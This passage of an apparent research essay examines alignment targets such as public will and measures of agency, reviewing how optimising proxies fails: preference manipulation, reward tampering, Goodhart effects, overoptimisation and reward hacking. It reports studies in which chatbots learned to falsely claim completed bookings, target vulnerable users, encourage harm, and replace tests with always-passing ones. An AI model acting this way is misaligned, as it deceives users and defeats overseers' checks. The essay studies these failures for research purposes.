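| The man as he was at the start | 5 × −100 = −500 | Leaves him alone |
| The man as he is each day | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | Makes him a believer |
| The man as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 | Makes him a believer |

Scoring by his current wishes rewards manipulation if the system has time to recover its initial loss, which here takes at least three days. Scoring by his final wishes rewards it even over a single day, because the video turns him into someone who approves of having seen it. Carroll and colleagues compare the first method to recommender systems trained on clicks over time, and the second to RLHF. In RLHF, people judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can score well by flattering them or hiding something.

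Scoring by his initial wishes protects the man if he starts as a sceptic, but it traps him if he starts as a believer. For a believer, showing a video every day scores 500. If he loses interest and asks the system to stop, it is still rewarded for drawing him back in, since his new wishes don't count. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again every year might not help, because a believer would ask for more videos.

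Serving a person's initial wishes can also lead a system to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he becomes miserable and wants to stop.

Konya and colleagues' ideal policy is close to scoring by initial wishes, because it follows humanity's will as it stands when the system acts. This removes the most direct reason to manipulate people. But each time the system measured that will again, people it had already influenced would keep asking for whatever they had learned to want.

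The mathematics can't always separate manipulation from legitimate influence. Suppose the videos are reading lessons and the man is a six-year-old who hates the first one and loves the rest. The numbers are the same, but most people would now want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of the problem doesn't always determine the right choice, so somebody has to make a moral judgement about which changes are acceptable.

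They compare eight ways of scoring in total, and each has a serious flaw.

- A system could go by the wishes people would have had without it. That requires knowing what those wishes would have been, and it gives up on helping people to improve their wishes any further.
- It could ignore everything beyond the next step. This prevents slow manipulation but encourages clickbait, which gets a click now and costs trust later. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.
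- It could go by one privileged set of wishes, such as those in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but someone has to choose the set.
- It could act only if every state of mind a person might reach would rate the result at least as highly as having no system at all. This is the safest option, but for the man and the videos it means doing nothing.

Applied to a country, the last rule would block any action that any citizen could come to oppose. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change. I think that optimism is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user can often complain or leave, but less so for a system that serves everyone.

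Using agency as the target partly avoids the problem. Heitzig and Potham's measure counts all the goals a person could reach, so the robot gains nothing just by making her want something easier. The robot may still gain by changing how she acts. Suppose a woman never travels on the Sabbath, and the robot's model of her behaviour includes this. The measure then treats any goal that requires a journey on Saturday as out of her reach, and persuading her to give up the practice would raise her score.

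### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulations that language models can learn to manipulate people for reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics.

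Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft when users wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users independent-minded and only a few gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and manipulate them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An inspector who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no more problems than before training.

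Two attempted fixes were disappointing. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Having another model remove bad conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that the setup for risky choices was unrealistic. The result therefore shows what a model can learn from approval when some users reward bad behaviour, but not how often real users reward it. Sharma and colleagues have since provided some evidence from real users, who gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

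### How far AI systems can change people's minds

Manipulating real people also requires the ability to influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 participants. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

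The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They picked the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional fundraisers did slightly worse than the debaters. Letting debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them narrowed its lead to 4.1 points.

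The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

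The AI also changed what people did with their money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

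For a system that follows people's wishes, the timing of the measurement therefore matters a lot. Suppose a proposal has an average rating of 45 out of 100. If an AI system argues for it, the average could be about 58 at the end of the conversation and about 47 ten months later. Waiting before the vote would remove most of the distortion, if the decision can wait and the system doesn't keep talking to people in the meantime.

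Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade people, so the experiment doesn't show that a system would learn to persuade because it was rewarded. Participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and many people would probably stop arguing with a chatbot long before 14 minutes had passed. Williams and colleagues showed that training can produce manipulation, but only of simulated users. Neither study tested whether training on real people's approval would teach a strong model to change their political views.

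### Changing the number itself

Persuasion works through people's opinions, but a system may also be able to interfere with the votes, sensors and software that turn those opinions into a reward. It could then raise the reward without improving anything. Researchers call this reward tampering.

Suppose a system runs a town's buses and earns one point for each of 1,000 residents who say they are satisfied. A better timetable would raise its score from 600 to 700, but rewriting the survey software could raise it to 1,000. The system could also threaten people until they say they are satisfied. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a machine that gets good feedback by kidnapping people's families.

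A system could interfere with the Will matrix by submitting items, influencing people before they vote, changing the stored totals, or adjusting the program that predicts missing votes. Almost all of the matrix would consist of predictions, so adjusting that program could change far more entries than persuading every voter on Earth.

A system that can tamper won't necessarily do so. Training strengthens behaviour that has led to reward, and a system that has never tampered has never been rewarded for it. *Reward Function Design* compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, although their brains would find it rewarding. Some addicts take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding. This is reassuring if the system has learned good goals, but a system with bad goals might alter its own reward function to protect them from correction.

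Developers can penalise tampering when they catch it, but *Reward Function Design* argues that the system can't distinguish a penalty for lying or stealing from a penalty for getting caught, so it may learn to hide what it does. The essay focuses more on rewards that also depend on what happens inside the system, such as whether it is thinking about deceiving someone. It also considers stopping some of the training before the system's motives fit the reward too closely. It presents both ideas as directions for research. One problem with stopping early is that the system's final motives may depend on the order in which it learned things.

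Separating the measurement from the system seems the most practical protection. An independent office could run the survey, keep the records and check a sample of the answers, much as election officials do. This would protect software and sensors reasonably well, but nobody can shield the people surveyed from the influence of a system that runs their hospitals and answers their questions.

### When the measure relies on a model of people

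A measure of agency doesn't need anyone's vote, but it has some of the same risks as voting. Heitzig and Potham's robot calculates people's power from a model of how they would behave if they had various goals, and that model can be wrong or altered, just as a vote count can.

Suppose a woman has a panel of eight buttons that each do something different, with labels in a language she can't read. If the model assumes that she can read them, it calculates that she can reach all eight outcomes reliably and has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. In fact she can only guess, so her chance of getting any particular outcome is one in eight, and with ζ = 2 her power is log₂(8 × (1/8)²) = −3 bits. The robot could raise its score by translating the labels, but the score would rise just as much if something made the model assume that she reads the language.

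Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training the robot's model, or in choosing its level of detail and its list of goals, could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. This can happen without the robot intending it. If developers compare several models and keep the one with which the robot scores best, they may select the one that most overestimates what people can do.

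The robot can also make its own predictions come true. Suppose it predicts that an elderly man will never use the stairs, so it moves his things downstairs and stops maintaining the handrail. He then stays downstairs, and the prediction looks accurate. Heitzig and Potham suggest that having the model predict what would happen if nobody acted on its prediction might help. The robot's own plans also affect the score, since what people can achieve depends on what the robot will do for them, so its reward changes as it learns a new policy.

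Someone else could build the model, keep the robot from changing it, and test it against real people. Testing would quickly show that the woman can't read the labels. But a fixed model goes out of date as people gain or lose skills. The measure also counts goals that a person will never pursue, and checking whether a voter would have managed to become a sailor if she had wanted to is much harder than polling her again about what she wants.

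## What happens when a strong optimiser maximises the measure

A measure of will or agency can be right in every case people have checked and still mislead a system that searches through cases nobody has checked. Suppose a town's planning system uses a program to predict residents' votes on park designs, then picks the design with the most predicted support. A few wrong predictions probably do little harm if the system compares ten designs, but if it compares ten billion, it is likely to find one that the program badly overrates. Comparing more designs increases the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the system searches for actions that score well.

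The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. His wording and the popular version of Goodhart's law both leave out why this happens and how much damage it does, which depend on the kind of error in the measure.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. All of them could affect a measure of will or agency.

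- *Regressional*: choosing the highest score also means choosing the luckiest error. If a city polls 30 residents about each of 1,000 proposals and adopts the most popular, the winner probably is popular, but it probably also drew an unusually friendly sample. A second poll would show less support.
- *Extremal*: very high scores come from situations unlike those in which people tested the measure. In ordinary elections, a higher turnout usually means that more people are having a say. A turnout of 99.9% usually means that the country is a dictatorship.
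- *Causal*: the measure and the goal normally go together, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. People with a lot of keys can usually get into a lot of places, because keys come with homes, cars and offices. Giving someone forty keys that fit no lock doesn't get her in anywhere.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other aims reacts to the measure. If a regulator rewards phone companies for offering more choice, a company can split one tariff into thirty that hardly differ.

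The remedies differ too. Polling more people reduces the role of luck, but it wouldn't help anyone interpret a turnout of 99.9%. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional kind unavoidable with any inexact measure, though it is the mildest. The adversary in the last kind can be the AI system, if it tampers with its own reward or manipulates the people who supply that reward.

### How much of the gain is real

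The regressional kind is easy to calculate. Let a plan's score *U* be its true value *V* plus an error *X*, where the errors have nothing to do with the values and both follow a normal bell curve around zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the average true value of plans with a score of *u*:

*u* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

Var is the variance, the square of the spread. If values and errors have the same spread, the fraction is one half, so half of the apparent gain is real. With a spread of 1 for each, the best-scoring plan out of 1,000 scores about 4.6 on average and is worth about 2.3. The best-scoring plan out of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4, so a larger search still finds a better plan, even though the score overstates its value.

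This changes if large errors are more common. Suppose the chance of an error above *x* points is 1/*x*³, for any *x* of at least 1. One plan in 1,000 then has an error above 10 points, which would practically never happen under the bell curve, and one in a million has an error above 100. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are this common.

| The system accepts only plans that score above | Average true value with bell-curve errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
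|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, raising the threshold for accepting a plan makes the accepted plans worse. Almost every plan that scores above 10 is an ordinary plan with a huge error, because excellent plans are much rarer than huge errors. At a threshold of 100, the average true value of the accepted plans is 0.03, about the same as for plans picked at random.

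*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both columns. If the errors are independent of the values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value falls back to that of an unselected plan as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and there is no limit to how good a plan can be, the average true value rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tails of the error determine the outcome. It calls Goodhart's law weak when too much optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

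Strong optimisation can fail even when errors have light tails, if the errors depend on the plans' true values. For example, a program might score very good and very bad plans exactly but make large, bell-curve errors about ordinary plans, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. Its errors average zero for every kind of plan. But under strong selection, nearly all the selected plans are ordinary ones with scores that are far too high, so their average true value settles at no more than 1. This case, adapted from one in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, seems realistic for public opinion. People may judge familiar proposals reliably, while a prediction program makes large errors about a whole class of mediocre ones.

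Measures of agency seem more exposed to huge errors than votes are. An entry in the Will matrix ranges from −1 to 1, so it can't be wrong by more than 2 points, although a total over an unlimited number of items can be. A faulty model could overstate the number of options a person has by any amount. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives some protection, because the score depends mostly on the least powerful people and a huge overestimate of one strong person's power barely changes it. But it gives no such protection if the model overestimates what everyone can do, which might happen if the model includes options that depend on reading labels people can't read.

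A designer could cap the score to rule out huge errors. Kwa and colleagues warn that this fails if the true stakes are also extreme. Their example is a stock-trading system whose score doesn't change with gains or losses beyond the cap. Similarly, a capped measure of public will might give a bad harvest and a famine the same score.

### What the measure leaves out

A measure's errors need not be random. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies measures that omit something people care about. In its example, the designers of a recommender system care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four levels. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they reward the system only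 for revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does real good at first, because revenue and engagement were neglected. After the second row, it keeps raising the measured total by taking attention away from things that are now worth more. Someone who checked the results early would have had good reason to trust the measure.

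Here the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in other cases the damage can be arbitrarily large, whichever incomplete measure the designers choose, if the system keeps optimising for long enough. Their theorem requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each extra unit of something is worth less and takes more resources to produce than the last. The theorem also requires that at least one thing the measure omits can become very bad.

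Both alignment targets leave things out. The Will matrix has no column for a wish that nobody has written down, and a list of goals may not include being left alone. But an omission is harmful only if the system can gain by sacrificing the thing left out. For example, if nobody writes down that they like the sound of church bells, the bells are safe until the system can gain from melting them down, reusing the tower or making the area quieter.

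### When a proxy is safe to maximise

A cautious designer might want a proxy that never rewards a loss of true value, however the system searches. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if some policy has a higher expected proxy score than another but a lower expected true value. Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher expected score never lowers the expected true value.

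In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less, so this proxy is hackable. If the robot earns a point for the attic and another for the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. This proxy gives equal scores to some policies that differ in worth, but it never scores a worse policy above a better one.

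That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1. Cleaning the attic half the time, and otherwise cleaning nothing, scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5. The proxy is now hackable, because switching from the first policy to the second raises the score while lowering the true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't change this. But for any finite list of policies, there is always some useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

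*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction, that the policies on the list must differ in more than one respect. It also proves a similar result about a system's model of the world. Even with the right reward, a system that plans with a wrong model can rank two policies in the wrong order, and on large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable. Limiting the system to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees a useful model that avoids such reversals. The paper does provide a weaker guarantee, but only within a limited planning horizon. That restriction would be awkward for a measure of agency, which needs a long horizon to distinguish a prisoner from a free woman.

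In these theorems, hackability means only that the mathematics alone can't rule out failure. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only flaw is giving a low score to some excellent policy, and such a policy does no harm. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also cite other researchers' experiments with deliberately flawed rewards, in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

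### How overoptimisation looks in practice

The best-known measurements are from 2022, when Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied chatbots based on GPT-3. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They used its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised the chatbots' answers against a small model and used the large one to measure how the "true" reward changed.

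One of their methods, best-of-*n*, has the chatbot write *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure the optimisation pressure, they calculated how far the resulting answers depart from the chatbot's usual ones. The departure is a quantity called KL divergence, which for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, the true reward closely follows the curve

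*d*(*a* − *bd*)

where *a* describes how fast the reward rises at first and *b* how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, values chosen only to illustrate the curve, the true reward peaks at *d* = 2.5 and returns to zero at *d* = 5.

| Answers compared | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
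| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

Comparing ten answers achieves over 70% of the best possible gain, so a designer who stopped far too early would lose little. The decline after the peak is slow. Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and that shape correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning also made the true reward rise and then fall, following a slightly different formula, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*). Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but didn't overoptimise more, which is mildly reassuring, although the comparison covered only two sizes.

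Normally distributed errors that are independent of true value can't explain the fall in true reward, because with such errors true reward would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to extremal failure. For example, a reward model might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and so reward answers that are too long to be useful.

Kwa and colleagues later looked for heavy-tailed scores in two publicly available reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chatbot, and also searched directly for strange strings with very high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, so overoptimisation in models like these probably arises because the errors depend on the true value, as in the example of ordinary plans. But their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and future reward models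 may behave differently.

A larger gap in the 2022 experiments is that they used a reward model in place of people, so they couldn't show what happens when people's ratings differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also said their chatbots were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that could.

### Reward hacking by recent models

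More recent language models have learned to score well without doing what their developers wanted. *Reward Function Design* gives a typical example, in which a system earns points when its code passes a set of tests. The system can write correct code or replace the tests with ones that always pass. Developers call the second approach reward hacking.

Hacking also makes test results harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how long a task a model can complete, and the model cheats on some attempts. Counting those attempts as successes makes the result partly a measure of skill at cheating, while counting them as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly. The measure may have been adequate for models that rarely cheated, but evaluators now have to decide what it is supposed to measure.

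A more capable system might study the scorer instead of the task. If the scorer were a program that predicts how people would vote, the system could look for cases where its predictions are wrong.

Learning to hack may also change how a model behaves in other settings. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that language models which learned to reward-hack on coding tasks in the company's production training environments later behaved in misaligned ways in unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this outside a company's production systems, and they published their code.

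They found the effect only in part, and rates of misalignment were low in every test but one. The Anthropic study had also suggested a remedy, telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable so that it doesn't learn to see itself as a cheat. In the institute's version, an instruction to hack led to the highest average misalignment. But Golechha and colleagues agreed with a commenter that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much about the remedy. The spread from hacking to wider misbehaviour is therefore a real concern, but it is less clear how often it happens and under what conditions.

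These systems had much narrower goals than maximising the will of humanity or anyone's agency. Goals such as passing tests are easier to specify and check, so the evidence, though indirect, is more worrying for the broader targets.

### What the general argument needs

It is tempting to conclude that maximising any proxy hard enough ends in disaster. The argument for this needs more than an imperfect proxy.

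- The gap between the proxy and the true objective has to affect which actions score best. If a measure doubles every true value, it is wrong about all of them, but the system still makes the right choices.
- The search has to be strong enough to find the actions that the measure overrates. A council that uses predicted votes to choose between three budgets applies very little pressure.
- Some of those actions have to be bad, and the system has to be able to take them. A system that can set a library's temperature only between 18 and 22 degrees can't do much harm with any reward function.

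If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, the true value keeps rising however strong the search is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem depends on assumptions about resources and about how bad the omitted things can get. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that the studies of Goodhart's law it reviews don't address which kinds of model would be informative about whether optimisation could end in human extinction. A recommender with four attributes can illustrate such an outcome but can't show that it is likely.

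For a system that runs a country according to the will of humanity, though, all three conditions look easy to meet. Nearly all of the Will matrix would be predictions, a powerful system would by assumption search well, and it would control hospitals and power stations. The last condition may be the easiest to change, because a designer who can't improve the measure can still limit what the system is allowed to do. A city, for example, can let software time the traffic lights but not rewrite the traffic laws.

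### Searching less hard

Another response is to keep the imperfect measure but optimise it less strongly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that this might work because typical actions avoid extremal failure, while optimising too hard leads to atypical ones.

Heitzig and Potham's soft maximisation chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(βᵣ*Q*), where *Q* is the action's score. Suppose their robot can choose among 1,000 ordinary actions that score 1 each and one terrible action that its model overrates. With βᵣ = 5, the robot takes the terrible action about 3% of the time if it scores 2, and 99.9% of the time if it scores 5. Soft maximisation therefore helps against small errors but hardly at all against large ones. Even at 3% per decision, the robot has about a 96% chance of taking a terrible action at least once in 100 such decisions. A lower βᵣ would reduce the danger, but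 it would also make the robot choose good actions less often.

Skalse and colleagues mention *quantilisers* as an alternative to maximising a reward. A quantiliser starts with familiar actions, such as those a careful official might take, ranks them by score and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. No action can become more than ten times as likely as it was for the official. If she would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantiliser would cause one at most once in 100,000. This limit holds however wrong the scores are, so it is a much better guarantee than soft maximisation gives. Best-of-*n* gives a similar guarantee, since keeping the best of 1,400 answers makes any particular answer at most 1,400 times as likely.

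A quantiliser is limited to what the official might have done. That may be fine for writing letters or approving building permits, but it is much less useful for problems that no official has solved, which are a large part of the reason for wanting a powerful system. The guarantee also weakens over many decisions. If the risk of disaster is one in 100,000 per decision, a system that makes a million decisions a day could cause ten disasters a day.

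Chatbot developers more often subtract a penalty for departing from the original chatbot's behaviour. Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original chatbot, so a larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its old behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. For a given distance from the original chatbot, it did not measurably increase true reward, though they thought this might depend on the details of their setup.

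Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original chatbot gives a particular bizarre answer once in a billion replies, and a fault in the reward model awards that answer a million points. A new chatbot gives it once in 10,000 replies and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 100 points, but its KL divergence from the original is about 0.001, so an ordinary penalty subtracts almost nothing from that gain. Users are no better off, because 9,999 replies in 10,000 are the same as before and the other one is nonsense.

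One strange action in 10,000 may be tolerable from a chatbot but might not be from a government. An official who signs one extra order but otherwise works as usual has barely changed her behaviour, yet that order may start a war. Kwa and colleagues mention a proposal by other researchers to penalise unfamiliar situations instead of unfamiliar actions, which would count the war as a large change. Their theorem shows that KL divergence can miss rare, extreme cases under that proposal too.

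### Updating the measure in time

People can revise the measure over time. In the recommender example, the designers could have reviewed the system when all four levels reached 5, and either stopped it or started rewarding diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeated updates of this kind can guarantee improvement. At each review, the designers reward whichever attributes would add the most value per unit of resources, until the leading attributes would add about the same amount.

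The guarantee assumes that the designers know what matters most at the moment, even if they can't measure everything. It also assumes that the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the updates. Without the assumption about waste, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that leaves everything outside its measure unchanged. This prevents the harm in their model, but in practice a system can't easily avoid affecting things that nobody has told it about.

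Gao and colleagues estimate how much updating the reward model would help reinforcement learning. If developers divide the training into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one, the final true reward rises by *b* × *d* × log *k*. A hundred rounds therefore add only twice as much reward as ten. This estimate comes from their formula rather than an experiment, and it assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round. Updates also don't remove the part of the problem that comes from lucky errors.

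For public will, updating would mean asking people again and correcting the predictions that turned out wrong. I think this is the most promising of these defences for decisions that people can reverse. A town that closes its main street to cars can poll residents after six months and reopen the street if they object, but it can't reverse the sale of its reservoir in the same way.

### Relying on what models already understand

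An optimistic reply is that this problem belongs to an earlier generation of AI. A boat-racing program that collects points by going in circles has no concept of a race. A modern language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and it can explain why splitting one phone tariff into thirty doesn't give customers more choice. Developers could have such a model judge actions by what people mean by "choice" or "consent", rather than count something that only correlates with them.

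This should shrink the gap between proxy and objective. In *Chain of Alignment*, for example, scores from GPT-4o agreed closely with expert ratings of answers about mental health. Initial training on human text probably also helps explain why today's chatbots mostly behave decently.

But a good judge of ordinary cases, such as the answers in that experiment, may still be a poor judge of the cases a strong search finds. People are also unsure how to apply their own concepts in unfamiliar situations. For example, nobody has settled what consent means when a system can predict someone's answer before asking, so a model that learned the concept perfectly from human writing would also learn this uncertainty.

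A model can also understand a concept without being motivated by it. Suppose raters reward honest answers but miss one false statement in ten. A chatbot that says whatever the raters will believe then earns at least as much reward as an honest one, and more when a falsehood pleases them and goes unnoticed. The better it understands people, the more easily it can identify those cases. Training on such ratings can therefore teach it to say what people will accept instead of what is true, even though it knows the difference. Similarly, a model may know that keys without locks give nobody any freedom and still hand them out if its training rewarded it for the number of keys.

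## What a concrete specification would have to show

Suppose a company offers to run a town's hospitals and power grid with a system that maximises the residents' agency. To judge the offer, the town council needs to know not only the formula but also what the company tested and which results would have made the company withdraw the offer. The known ways that measures of agency fail suggest nine tests.

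- **Who is included.** The company publishes a rule that settles hard cases, such as a child, a man with dementia and a village downwind of the power station. It also shows that the people it measured match the rule.
- **The measure tracks the concept.** Scores agree with other good evidence about people's will or agency, including in cases the designers didn't pick.
- **The data determine the quantity.** Designers simulate towns whose true will or agency they know, and recover it from the data they would really have. If two towns differ in agency but produce the same data, the method fails.
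- **Someone has stated the aggregation conditions.** The designers list which conditions, such as Arrow's, their rule keeps and which it gives up, with examples of who loses.
- **The reward can express the goal.** In a world small enough to solve exactly, the best-scoring policy does what the goal says in plain words, such as "share help fairly and never lock anyone in".
- **Changing people or records doesn't pay.** The testers give the system easy chances to flatter voters or edit files, and taking them doesn't raise its score.
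- **The true objective keeps rising.** As the system optimises harder, independent judges keep finding its actions at least as good as before.
- **Someone can compute it at scale.** Estimates match exact values where both are available, and the cost stays affordable as the number of people grows.
- **People can correct errors after deployment.** In a drill, testers plant a fault in the measure. Other people notice it through ordinary complaints and fix it, and the system doesn't resist.

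### Whether the number measures the concept

Nobody can observe a person's will or agency directly, so every measure has to infer it from something observable. Social scientists face the same problem when they measure social class or a teacher's skill. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings together social scientists' methods for checking such measures.

A reliable measure gives about the same result twice if nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who received a score of 6 out of 100 from a statistical model one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. A similar check for Chain of Alignment would repeat the process with new participants and experts to see whether the two sets of rules rank the same answers alike.

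A measure can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish seven aspects of validity. The last column applies each to agency.

| Aspect | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A prisoner scores lower than a free woman |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept? | Understanding counts as well as options |
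| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures? | Scores follow people's own reports of control |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Scores don't simply follow income |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts? | People with low scores more often abandon their plans |
| Hypothesis | Does it support accepted findings? | Scores rise when adults learn to read |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Care homes don't add pointless choices to raise it |

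Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and one of their examples shows how a sensible measure can go wrong. Some American health programmes chose patients for extra care by predicting whose care would cost the most, assuming that cost reflects need. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

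A measure of agency could repeat this mistake. Effective empowerment doesn't count options that people never use. If a woman stopped going to the library when her bus route was cut, her score won't fall when the library closes.

Agreement between two measures is reassuring only if they don't share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a score that predicts reoffending from arrests will probably agree with other scores that use arrests, even though police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes. The Chain of Alignment score has a milder version of this problem. Mental health experts helped write its rules, and mental health experts also provided the ratings used to check it, so the score and the ratings could share a professional blind spot.

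The score also depends on GPT-4o's grades, and Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not grade as an expert would. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Averaging several grades helps if the grader is sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh, but not if it always gives a warm tone higher grades. A chatbot trained on those grades will learn to sound warm.

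No experiment can settle what agency is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that putting them in mathematical terms hides them from the people they affect. Definitions of agency raise the same problem. A rich man with delusions has plenty of agency if agency means having options, but much less if it means seeing his situation clearly. A company that counts only his options is making a value judgment and should disclose it.

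### Four specifications against the tests

In the table below, *shown* means a proof or an experiment supports the claim, at least on a small scale. *Argued* means someone has given reasons for the claim, but they haven't been properly tested yet. *Open* means nobody has an answer, or what we know so far counts against the claim. A claim that needs several steps gets the mark of its weakest step.

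| Test | Will matrix policy | Chain of Alignment score | Effective empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is included | Argued | Open | Open | Open |
| Tracks the concept | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Data determine it | Open | Shown | Shown | Open |
| Aggregation conditions | Open | Argued | Open | Shown |
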